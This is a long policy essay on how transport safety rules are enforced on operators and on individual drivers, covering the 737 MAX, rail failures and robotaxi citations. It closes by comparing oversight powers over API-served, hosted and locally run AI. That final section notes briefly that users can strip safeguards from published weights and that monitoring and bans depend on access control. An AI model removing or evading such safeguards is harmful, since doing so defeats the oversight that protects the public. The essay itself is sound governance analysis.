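Badly designed liability rules can discourage companies from acting as gatekeepers. Zittrain describes two American court cases about defamatory messages on early online services. In 1991, CompuServe avoided liability because the court believed it did not screen what its users posted. In 1995, a court held that Prodigy had taken on more responsibility because it did screen posts. A company that read both decisions might reasonably have stopped screening. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision by statute.

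Technology can also remove the gatekeeper. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software, because newer programs often had no central service for a court to shut down. He predicted that regulators would instead ask software developers to keep the ability to recall or alter programs on users' computers. This would restore some control after a sale, but it would also affect users who had done nothing wrong.

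### What the models leave out

Kraakman counted the costs that gatekeeping imposes on innocent people, but a simple comparison of expected harm with the cost of precautions can leave them out. Suppose the $1,000 precaution is a device that reports every journey to the carmaker, and the driver would pay $4,500 to keep her journeys private. The device then costs $5,500 in total to prevent $5,000 of expected harm, so it is no longer worthwhile.

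Economic theory can account for privacy and freedom. Shavell counts anything people care about as part of their welfare, and he notes that a society that values the benefits of driving would punish accidents less severely than one that only wanted fewer crashes. Hay and Spier say their model could also include safety features that make a product less useful. This matters because users may dislike such features, as motorists disliked seat-belt interlocks.

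Shavell usually leaves fairness and income distribution out of his analysis. He argues that governments can use taxes and benefits to correct any unfair effects of liability rules on rich and poor, but acknowledges that they may not. Residual liability could be hard on careful people with little money, who would pay more for a product because other buyers might cause harm they cannot pay for.

Even a buyer's valuation leaves out benefits to other people. An owner who is free to take her car apart may find a better way to repair it and show her neighbours for free. If residual liability makes the car too expensive for her, or the manufacturer locks the engine to limit its liability, her neighbours lose too, but demand for the car does not reflect their loss.

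## Can the rules be enforced on a few operators and on millions of drivers?

A safety rule works only if someone can identify and act against those who break it, which is easier when there are few parties to watch. Federal safety regulators in the United States oversee fewer than 100 airlines, about 1,850 air taxi firms and roughly 800 railways. NHTSA counted 309.3 million registered vehicles and 239.8 million licensed drivers in 2024, or more than 80,000 drivers for each of those companies.

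Enforcing rules on a few operators is harder than their small number makes it look. A large airline has hundreds of aircraft and thousands of pilots, and government inspectors cannot watch them all. So the regulator requires the airline to supervise its own staff, then checks that it does. Ordinary drivers have no company supervising them, so the state has to enforce the rules on them directly.

### Inspecting, fining and grounding an operator

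The FAA assigns inspectors to each airline. They can examine its maintenance and training records and ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. If they find a problem, the FAA can ask the airline to correct it, fine the airline, or suspend or revoke its certificate. The airline can appeal a suspension or revocation to the NTSB. The Federal Railroad Administration also has inspectors, and it can fine a railway or order it to immediately stop using dangerous track or equipment. After a serious incident, flight recorders and locomotive event recorders make it hard for a company to deny what happened.

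A regulator can also ground aircraft. Unlike a car recall, this doesn't depend on persuading many individual owners to visit a garage. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type the next day, and airlines began flying them again about three weeks later, after inspecting them.

The most severe penalty is often the hardest to use. Revoking a major airline's certificate would strand its passengers and put thousands of people out of work, so the airline may doubt that the regulator would do it. Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators need a range of penalties, starting with persuasion and warnings and becoming harsher only if the company doesn't respond. This approach suits a regulator that deals with the same few companies every week, though such frequent contact can also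 make it too sympathetic to them.

### Confidential reports

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

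The FAA set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. Its analysts can telephone whoever filed a report for details. They then remove anything that would identify that person and send out warnings about the hazard.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. When the FAA learns of a mistake in another way, it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.

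The FAA waives some penalties in exchange for information that it would not otherwise get. This is worthwhile when most mistakes are honest and many people could make the same one. The waiver excludes deliberate offences because the information would not justify giving up the penalty.

Railways have a similar programme, also run by NASA, but joining is voluntary. After a freight train carrying chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the largest freight railways promised to take part. They then disagreed with the unions over whether they could discipline workers who repeatedly reported the same mistake. The unions feared that the threat of discipline would stop workers from reporting.

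A driver who nearly hits a cyclist at a badly designed junction can write to the council, but nobody expects her to, and nobody will pass her account on to the other drivers who use the junction.

### The odds of catching a drunk driver

For drivers, enforcement depends mainly on deterrence. In the simplest model, an offender compares the benefit of the offence with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × penalty if caught

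In a report for NHTSA, Zador, Krawchuk and Moore (2000) used a 1995 national survey to estimate the first factor for drunk driving. They found that police made one arrest for every 88 trips by drivers over the legal limit. A rougher calculation for 2010 gives one arrest for every 80 trips. Police made about 1.4 million drunk-driving arrests that year, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated from people's own accounts that Americans drove drunk about 112 million times.

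Suppose an arrest costs the driver $10,000 in fines, legal fees and higher insurance premiums. With a one in 88 chance of arrest, the expected penalty is about $114 per trip. This is more than most people would pay for a taxi home, so a driver who did the calculation would take the taxi.

Many drivers evidently don't do it. Alcohol impairs their judgement, and their own experience may suggest that the risk is negligible. Someone who drives drunk once a month has an 87% chance of getting through a year without an arrest, and someone who drives drunk every week has a 55% chance.

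In the model, doubling the chance of arrest has the same effect as doubling the penalty, since either would raise the expected penalty to about $227. In practice, criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. Harsher rules can also give an offender more reason to flee. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* (2026) cites French and Gumus's study of American states from 1982 to 2008, which found that lower alcohol limits were associated with higher rates of hit-and-run deaths but not of other road deaths. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense if some drunk drivers flee to avoid a breath test.

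Concentrating on known offenders would miss most of the drunk drivers in fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates that 25% of the car drivers in fatal crashes that year were over the 0.08% blood-alcohol limit. According to NHTSA's *Motorcycles* (2026), only 2.7% of car drivers in fatal crashes had a drunk-driving conviction in the previous five years. Even if all of those convicted drivers were drunk again, they would make up only about a ninth of the drunk car drivers.

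Only 4% of the large-truck drivers in fatal crashes were over the alcohol limit. Companies that employ commercial truck drivers must test a random sample of them for alcohol and drugs each year, and a driver who fails cannot simply return to work. But truck drivers also do less of their driving late on weekend nights, so employers' oversight probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them and other drivers.

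### Drivers without licences and drivers who flee

A licensing system does little to stop people from driving without a licence. In 2024, 14% of car and light-truck drivers and 35% of motorcycle riders in fatal crashes had no valid licence. The motorcycle figure includes people licensed to drive a car but not to ride a motorcycle.

Some of these people never had a licence, and others had lost theirs. Suspension keeps a dangerous driver off the road only if he obeys it or the police happen to stop him. He may also drop his insurance. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2026) reports that 82% of unlicensed drivers in fatal crashes in Washington State had no valid liability cover. So when the licensing office can't keep a driver off the road, his victims often can't recover anything from him.

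Other drivers leave after a crash before anyone can identify them. Police recorded 919,292 hit-and-run crashes in 2023, 15% of all crashes they recorded, according to the AAA Foundation. Most were minor, but they injured about 243,000 people. NHTSA counts 2,911 deaths in hit-and-run crashes that year and 2,758 in 2024, about 7% of all road deaths. Between 1982 and 2010, that share never rose above 4.4%.

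A quarter of the pedestrians killed on American roads in 2024 were hit in crashes where a driver fled, compared with about 2% of people killed inside vehicles in the years the AAA Foundation studied. One likely reason is that a car can usually still be driven after hitting a pedestrian, while a crash that kills someone in a car often wrecks both vehicles.

Drivers seem to flee more often when there are fewer witnesses. From 2017 to 2023, 34% of pedestrian deaths between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. involved a hit-and-run, compared with 11% between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. This fits the deterrence model, although drunk drivers, who have an extra reason to flee, are also more common at night. The geographic pattern fits less well, because the share was higher in large cities (33%) than in rural areas (17%), where drivers might expect fewer witnesses. Perhaps a car is harder to find in a city because there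 are so many others.

Police eventually catch slightly less than half of the drivers who flee fatal crashes, according to a study by Kasha and Tefft. About 40% of those caught had no valid licence. The drivers who escaped were never identified, and they may differ from those who were caught.

An airline could hardly leave the scene of an accident unidentified, as a hit-and-run driver can. Air traffic controllers know which aircraft is where, flight recorders record events, and hundreds of passengers know the flight number. The airline might still hide poor maintenance.

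### What enforcement has achieved on the roads

Poor odds of catching each offender do not make traffic law useless. Three kinds of enforcement have good evidence behind them.

Police in Australia began large-scale random breath testing in the 1980s, stopping drivers whether or not they seemed drunk. American police also run checkpoints but may test only drivers they suspect. Elder and colleagues (2002) reviewed studies of both methods and found that checkpoints typically cut alcohol-related crashes by about 20%, with similar effects for the two methods. Checkpoints reach far more drivers than police arrest at them, because anyone who sees or hears about one may decide she is more likely to be caught driving drunk.

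Drunk-driving crashes killed 11,904 people in the United States in 2024. A 20% reduction nationwide would save about 2,400 lives a year. Adding checkpoints would save fewer, because most states already use them.

Laws requiring seat belts cut deaths by a median of 9% in the studies that Dinh-Zarr and colleagues (2001) reviewed. Deaths fell by a further 8% where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, compared with places where they needed another reason. Belt use among adults in front seats had reached 91.2% by 2024, according to NHTSA. The laws have led most people to wear belts, but the minority who still don't account for about half of the deaths in cars and light trucks.

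Wilson and colleagues (2010) reviewed 35 studies of speed cameras for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Fatal and serious crashes near cameras fell by 11% to 44%. Few of the studies were rigorous. Authorities also tend to put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, and crashes at some of those sites would have fallen anyway. But the studies agreed on the direction of the effect. Cameras can also check every passing car, which police officers cannot do.

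Many people would still die in crashes even if these rules were perfectly enforced. Of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes in 2024, 57% were not speeding, drunk or unbelted, as far as investigators could tell. Some were not at fault. Others were tired, distracted or unlucky, and police have no test for tiredness like the breath test for alcohol.

### Where governments can control driving

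Governments regulate driving partly through a few organisations and records that nearly every driver depends on, so they don't have to deal with drivers one at a time for every purpose.

A few dozen companies build almost all new cars, so one federal standard can put an airbag or a reversing camera in every new vehicle. The standard doesn't depend on drivers' cooperation, but it takes many years to reach the whole fleet because people keep their old cars.

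Licensing offices decide who may drive, and insurers charge higher premiums to people with convictions or crashes. Both influence ordinary motorists, who want to keep their licences and pay less for insurance. They have much less influence on someone who already drives with neither a licence nor insurance.

Speed cameras rely on number plates, which identify the vehicle rather than the driver. Some American cities therefore fine the owner regardless of who was driving, usually without adding points to anyone's licence. Britain instead requires the owner to name the driver and makes refusal an offence.

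The same weakness affects hit-and-run investigations. Among drivers who fled fatal crashes and were caught by police, only 43.5% owned the vehicle, according to the AAA Foundation. Another 39.5% were driving someone else's private vehicle, 7.2% were in a company or government vehicle, and only 1.6% had stolen the vehicle. A plate number would therefore lead police to someone other than the driver more than half the time, though that person would usually know who had the car.

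### Small drones

Small drones are user-run aircraft. The FAA requires owners to register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams and mark it with its registration number, much like a number plate on a car. A federal court struck down this requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, because an earlier law had barred the FAA from regulating model aircraft. Congress restored it that December.

People on the ground can't read the registration number on a small drone in flight, so the FAA added remote identification. The drone must broadcast its identity, position and height by radio, and the location of either the person controlling it or its take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match it to a name. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024.

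The rule depends on police who know how to use it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2024 that many state and local police forces knew little about remote identification. The FAA was still developing a tool to give them quick access to drone registration details. Police also can't use remote identification on a drone that sends no signal, and a person who intends to fly over a prison or a wildfire can build a drone without a transmitter or disable the transmitter on an existing one.

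The FAA gets more help from manufacturers, which must build remote identification into most new drones, so a careless hobbyist complies without doing anything. But manufacturers can remove safeguards that the law does not require. The Chinese company DJI, which makes most of the drones Americans fly, used to program them not to take off near airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025, it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, and said responsibility belonged with the operator.

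### Giving a ticket to a car with no driver

Unlike a hit-and-run driver, the company responsible for a robotaxi is easy to identify, but traffic law was written for a person with a licence. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because a ticket for a moving violation had to go to a human driver.

Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The new rules implement a state law known as AB 1777. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure:

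- The officer may speak to the car's remote operator, then leaves the notice with the registration papers in the car or gives it to a company representative at the scene.
- The company must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours.
- If the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours.
- If the company fails to send it, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

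The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company must fix. It can restrict or suspend the permit if the company can't correct the fault or keeps breaking the rules, a DMV spokesman said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026). A notice can lead to a software change in every car in the fleet, whereas a ticket aims to change one person's behaviour.

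The DMV's procedure sets no fine for the traffic violation itself. A motorist who made the same U-turn would pay a fine and get a point on her licence, so people might understandably think the company is treated leniently. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation analysed an early draft of the law in *AB 1777* (2024). The draft gave companies 60 days to fix an error after a conviction, but the committee could not tell what would happen if they didn't. It also pointed out that licence points, which raise a driver's insurance premiums and can lead to the loss of her licence, have no obvious equivalent for a robotaxi.

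A fine as small as a motorist's would hardly affect a company as large as Alphabet, which owns Waymo. Permit restrictions cost much more because they reduce how many rides the company can sell. But the DMV is unlikely to restrict a permit over one illegal turn, so minor offences may have no direct cost unless they form a pattern. Larger fines that increase with each repeat offence could give minor offences a direct cost.

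The DMV's new power to impose partial restrictions may matter more than the notices. According to the committee, the department's only formal penalty was previously to take away a company's permit. In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine that had its emergency lights on. The DMV took no formal action, though Cruise agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet after talking to the department. Cruise later lost its permits to operate and test driverless cars. Under the new rules, the DMV can instead limit the size of a fleet, its speed, or the places and weather in which it operates.

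Emergency officials can now order companies to clear an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Officials could not expect the same result from ordering every private motorist in the area to leave.

Incidents on freeways soon tested these arrangements. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the DMV imposed restrictions and required corrections. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA's letter to the company (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) notes that Waymo owned every affected vehicle. Waymo therefore had no other owners to trace or persuade, the step that delayed the Takata repairs.

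The recall and the earlier restrictions did not solve the problem. In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all California freeways starting 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

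The order covered the whole fleet at once, and Waymo went further than California required. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company also restricted its freeway driving in other markets while it reviewed its performance. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Burlingame incident and that no car hit anything, but the DMV acted because the fault had been repeated. A human driver who strayed into a construction zone without hitting anyone would have received a ticket at most, and other drivers would not have had to change anything.

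Waymo can keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Before it can resume driverless trips there, it must prove to the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

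## How do operator-run systems fail?

California could take every Waymo car off the freeway at once because one company ran them all. For the same reason, one mistake by the company can put its whole fleet at risk. Airlines and railways have failed this way too, sometimes because the regulator relied on the company, and sometimes because several organisations each had part of a duty and none of them acted.

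### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The failure began with the manufacturer and its regulator, the FAA, not with either airline.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate for their effect on handling. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing left it out of the manuals, and most pilots didn't know it existed, as Yamat and Stengle report in *Boeing won’t face a criminal conspiracy charge* (2025). In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing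 was marketing the MAX as an updated 737 that needed little extra pilot training, so it had a commercial reason to play down the change.

Lion Air also made mistakes. Indonesian investigators found that the aircraft had a miscalibrated sensor, and that the airline let it fly again after the same fault had appeared on the previous flight. But before the first crash, airlines couldn't train their pilots to handle a system that Boeing hadn't told them about.

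### A regulator that relied on the company

The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do part of the certification work on the agency's behalf. The practical case for this is that Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any outsider and that, according to World of Aviation, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees. But these engineers are approving the work of the company that pays them.

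The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the arrangement for delegating FAA work to Boeing employees did not ensure that those employees were independent enough.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules. The committee's staff replied that the rules needed fixing if a compliant model could crash twice in five months.

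Democratic staff wrote that report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, which had a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The agency was deciding at the time whether the MAX could fly again.

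The original certification is better evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing than that Boeing had captured it. An understaffed office can't object to a change it doesn't understand, whether or not it favors the manufacturer. The simulator tests are harder to excuse, because by then the FAA knew what MCAS could do.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees do its work. The inspector general's office made 14 recommendations and still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to an old design, as Boeing did when it put MCAS on the MAX.

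### The criminal and civil cases

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS, and agreed the same day to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Two days before that term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, as a lawyer for the victims' families points out in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

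The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* reports that prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025, the department agreed not to prosecute Boeing.

In return, Boeing promised $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. It could choose its own compliance consultant, and the court would not appoint an independent monitor. The department argued that a trial might end with no further punishment. Nearly 100 families opposed the deal, while the families of 110 victims supported it or did not object.

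O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He held that he could not block it just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' petitions in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) and held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). No court has convicted Boeing over the crashes.

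The civil cases went much better for the families. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so juries only had to decide how much it owed. They awarded $28.45 million to one victim's family in November 2025 and $49.5 million to another's in May 2026, according to Arab News' *US jury awards $49.5M to the family of a woman killed*. A third family won $29 million in August, as RTHK's *US$29mn awarded to family of Boeing 737 MAX victim* (2026) reports. Most of the other families settled confidentially. Boeing was easy to find and able to pay, so the case does well on the payment test even though the prosecution achieved little.

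### One fault in every aircraft

Every 737 MAX had MCAS, so the Lion Air crash was a warning about the whole fleet. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December 2018, three months before the Ethiopian crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

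China grounded its MAX aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA waited two more days, until most other countries had acted. The aircraft then stayed on the ground for 20 months, and Boeing estimated in January 2020 that this would cost it more than $18 billion. Grounding was a far larger penalty than the criminal settlement, and it prevented a third crash from the same fault, but the FAA did it one crash too late. After the Alaska Airlines blowout, the FAA acted within a day, although nobody had died.

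### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The airline appears to have done its job. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), its pilots were qualified and probably well rested, and its aircraft was properly maintained.

The FAA both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, so it had drawn the helicopter route that passed beneath the airliners' approach path. In its preliminary report, the NTSB counted 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Local controllers had raised concerns. The FAA neither analysed the data properly nor acted in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led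 to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

About 90 seconds before the collision, one controller was handling 12 aircraft, including both helicopters and airliners. The helicopter crew said they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, but they flew into it. They were also above the route's maximum height. These facts would have made it easy to blame the people on duty.

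The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes these errors among the causes but first lists the FAA's route design and its failure to act on warnings. It also faults the Army for not ensuring that its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The investigators, who work for neither the FAA nor the Army, traced the errors to decisions made years earlier.

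Other institutions have been less successful at this. Prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In its 2026 ruling, the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes, even though Boeing had left the system involved out of the manual.

The NTSB can publish its findings but can't make anyone follow them. Six weeks after the collision, it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route when airliners were using the crossing runways, and the FAA did. But the FAA had not acted on the NTSB's earlier recommendations for cockpit equipment that receives other aircraft's positions. With it, the airline crew could have had their first alert 59 seconds before impact.

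### Split duties on the railways

After Britain privatised its railways in the 1990s, Railtrack owned the track, contractors maintained it, and other companies ran the trains. On 17 October 2000, a rail broke under an express travelling at about 115 miles an hour near Hatfield, north of London. Four passengers died and more than 70 people were hurt. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known for months that the rail was cracked. Replacement rails were available, but nobody had installed them.

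Railtrack did not know how many other rails had similar cracks, because it had contracted out much of the engineering knowledge it needed. It imposed more than a thousand emergency speed limits, which disrupted the network for months. The crash cost it £733 million in repairs and compensation. The government put the company into administration in October 2001, and a year later Network Rail, which had no shareholders, took over.

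Prosecutors charged managers and both companies with manslaughter, but those charges failed. At the time, convicting a large company required proof that a particular senior person was personally guilty, which was difficult when many people had each made part of the decision. The courts convicted both companies of safety offences. Balfour Beatty paid £7.5 million after an appeal, and Network Rail paid £3.5 million for Railtrack's offences. In 2007, Parliament replaced the manslaughter test with one based on how a company's senior management organises its activities.

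Network Rail brought track maintenance in-house, so one organisation had both the duty to maintain the track and the knowledge of its condition, but track failures did not end. Faulty points (the movable rails that switch a train between tracks) caused a derailment that killed seven people at Potters Bar in 2002, before the change, and another that killed one person at Grayrigg in 2007, after it.

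In Spain, the state company Adif manages the high-speed lines, and companies such as Iryo and Renfe run trains on them. At Adamuz in January 2026, an Iryo train derailed on a broken rail and a Renfe train hit it. The rail had probably been broken for about 22 hours, and 47 trains had passed over it (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026, *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy*).

At 9.47 p.m. on the day before the derailment, the track's electrical circuit recorded a voltage drop from 2.182 to 1.540, and the voltage stayed there. But nobody had set up the monitoring system to raise an alert for a drop of that kind, according to The Olive Press' *Adamuz train disaster* (2026). Investigators think that detecting the break in the track would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment.

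Adif already had evidence that its circuits missed many breaks. Its track systems had caught only 18 of the 44 broken rails it had recorded since 2017. Maintenance workers found 17, and train drivers found nine. In November, investigators warned that a similar break could still go undetected.

RTVE's *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía* (2026) reported on 27 November that the Spanish police had sent the judge a report on the track. The police concluded that the weld thought to have caused the crash broke the rules, that the line had an abnormal number of defects, and that Adif had received warnings. These are not a court's findings. In April, Adif's president had called an earlier police report "not well interpreted", according to Ara's *The president of Adif casts doubt on the Civil Guard's report* (2026).

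The accident investigators have at least published their evidence early. The rail accident commission, CIAF (2026), released its first findings five days after the crash. Its successor made a first recommendation before the final report, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026). These early publications identified the gap in detection, but they have not yet led to a fix.

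### The cost of keeping small operators out

Strict duties are expensive, and large companies can spread the cost over more passengers. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, Congress required most new airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. Both pilots in the crash had more than 1,500 hours. Regional airlines blame the rule for a pilot shortage that ended flights to some small cities, though the largest pilots' union disputes this. If the airlines are right, the rule has led some travellers to drive instead, which is far more dangerous over the same distance.

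Lighter duties, like those for one-pilot air taxi firms, keep small operators in the market but may reduce safety. Some market concentration has little to do with operating rules. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, so when airlines lost confidence in Boeing's 737 MAX, the only other major supplier was Airbus, which had a long waiting list.

### Caps on what operators pay

A liability cap can be low compared with what juries award, as the 737 MAX verdicts show. The three awards average about $35.7 million. At that rate, awards for the deaths of 12 passengers would exceed the $401.9 million cap on claims from a single American rail accident. The average is probably higher than the typical claim, because the three families had refused to settle and the awards included compensation for the victims' terror before the crash.

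Once claims reach the liability cap, a wealthy railway has the same weak incentive to prevent further harm as a driver with no savings. The main objection is that operators can lose more than damages. Railtrack lost its business after a crash that killed four people, and a cap on passengers' claims would not have prevented that loss.

### Failures on the road

Suppose two transport systems each kill 1,000 people in a decade. In the first, about 100 people die each year in separate crashes, and the annual total is usually between 80 and 120. In the second, nobody dies for nine years and then a single disaster kills 1,000. The average risk is the same, but the second system looks safe until the disaster, and only the disaster is likely to lead to a public inquiry.

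Roads are much closer to the first system. In 2025, as many people died on American roads every three and a half days, on average, as died in the two MAX crashes. One driver's mistake doesn't make drivers elsewhere more likely to crash, and no authority has to shut the road network while investigators find the cause of a crash.

But scattered crashes can hide a fault that many cars share. In the early 2000s, General Motors began selling cars with an ignition switch that could slip while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its engineers knew about the problem for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The crashes happened one at a time, in different places, and investigators could often blame a driver who was speeding or not wearing a seat belt. The two MAX crashes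 killed more people, but they happened within five months of each other and were hard to treat as unrelated.

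## How closely does API-served AI resemble an airline, and locally run AI a car?

An AI provider has many of the powers that an airline has over its flights. The provider can refuse a request, ban a customer or switch the model off. Someone who runs a model on her own computer is more like a motorist, because she can decide what to do with it without anyone else's agreement.

The table compares the two arrangements, and the hosted open models between them, on six functions that mattered in transport.

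| Who can... | API-served | Hosted open | Locally run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user? | The provider, from the account and payment | The host; usually not the developer | Nobody, unless the user chooses to say |
| Watch use? | The provider | The host | Only the user |
| Refuse a request? | The provider, by training the model, filtering requests and banning users | The host, with its own filters and bans | Only the model's training stands in the way |
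| Fix a fault? | The provider, for every customer at once | The host, for its own customers | Each user, by installing a new version |
| Withdraw the system? | The provider | The host, but other hosts can carry on | Nobody |
| Keep records? | The provider | The host | The user, if she wants to |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains why the columns differ so much. Monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model, and a developer permanently gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards in published weights.

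The first column lists powers, which a provider may or may not use. An American airline must use most of them to keep its certificate, but an American AI provider needs no certificate. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on hosted AI, and found that major companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them. That rating assumes a cooperative provider and a user of low or medium skill. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that ran the service itself.

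Providers resemble airlines least in how well they know their customers. An airline can match a passport to a face, but a provider sees an account, and a program often sends the requests. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that access keys behaving like automated agents sent 79% of the marketplace's tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in November, but it warns that classifying a key this way does not show who or what is behind it. If the customer is a company with its own app, the provider may know the company but none of the people who use the app.

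### Hosts

A company that hosts an open-weight model is an operator, like an airline flying jets that someone else built. It can do nearly everything a provider can, but only for its own customers. Someone refused by one host can try another, and the number of companies running models on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year. A single host therefore fails Kraakman's test for a gatekeeper, which was whether it could stop the misconduct wherever else the wrongdoer might go.

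Much open-model use goes through hosts. Open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. So publishing a model's weights doesn't put all its use beyond the reach of enforcement, because many people would rather pay a company to run the model than run it themselves.

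The developer may keep some control over hosts by contract. TechInformed reports that the licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The requirement does not apply to companies that use the model internally. A developer could use such an agreement to require filters or record-keeping, but it would have to find and sue any host that ignored the terms.

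### An office model and a home agent

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers for its staff, the developer can't see or control how they use it, but the company can. It knows its employees, can log what they ask and can take away access from anyone who misuses the model. The nearest transport case is a truck fleet, where the employer supervises the drivers, except that a truck company must register as a carrier. Someone who runs a model for a one-person company has no supervisor, like a truck driver who owns his truck.

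In the reverse case, a person runs an agent at home, but the agent calls a provider's model over the internet. An agent is a program that uses a model to pursue a goal by calling tools and taking actions. The provider sees the requests and can refuse them. The user decides which files the agent can open, whether it can spend money and whether it needs approval before acting.

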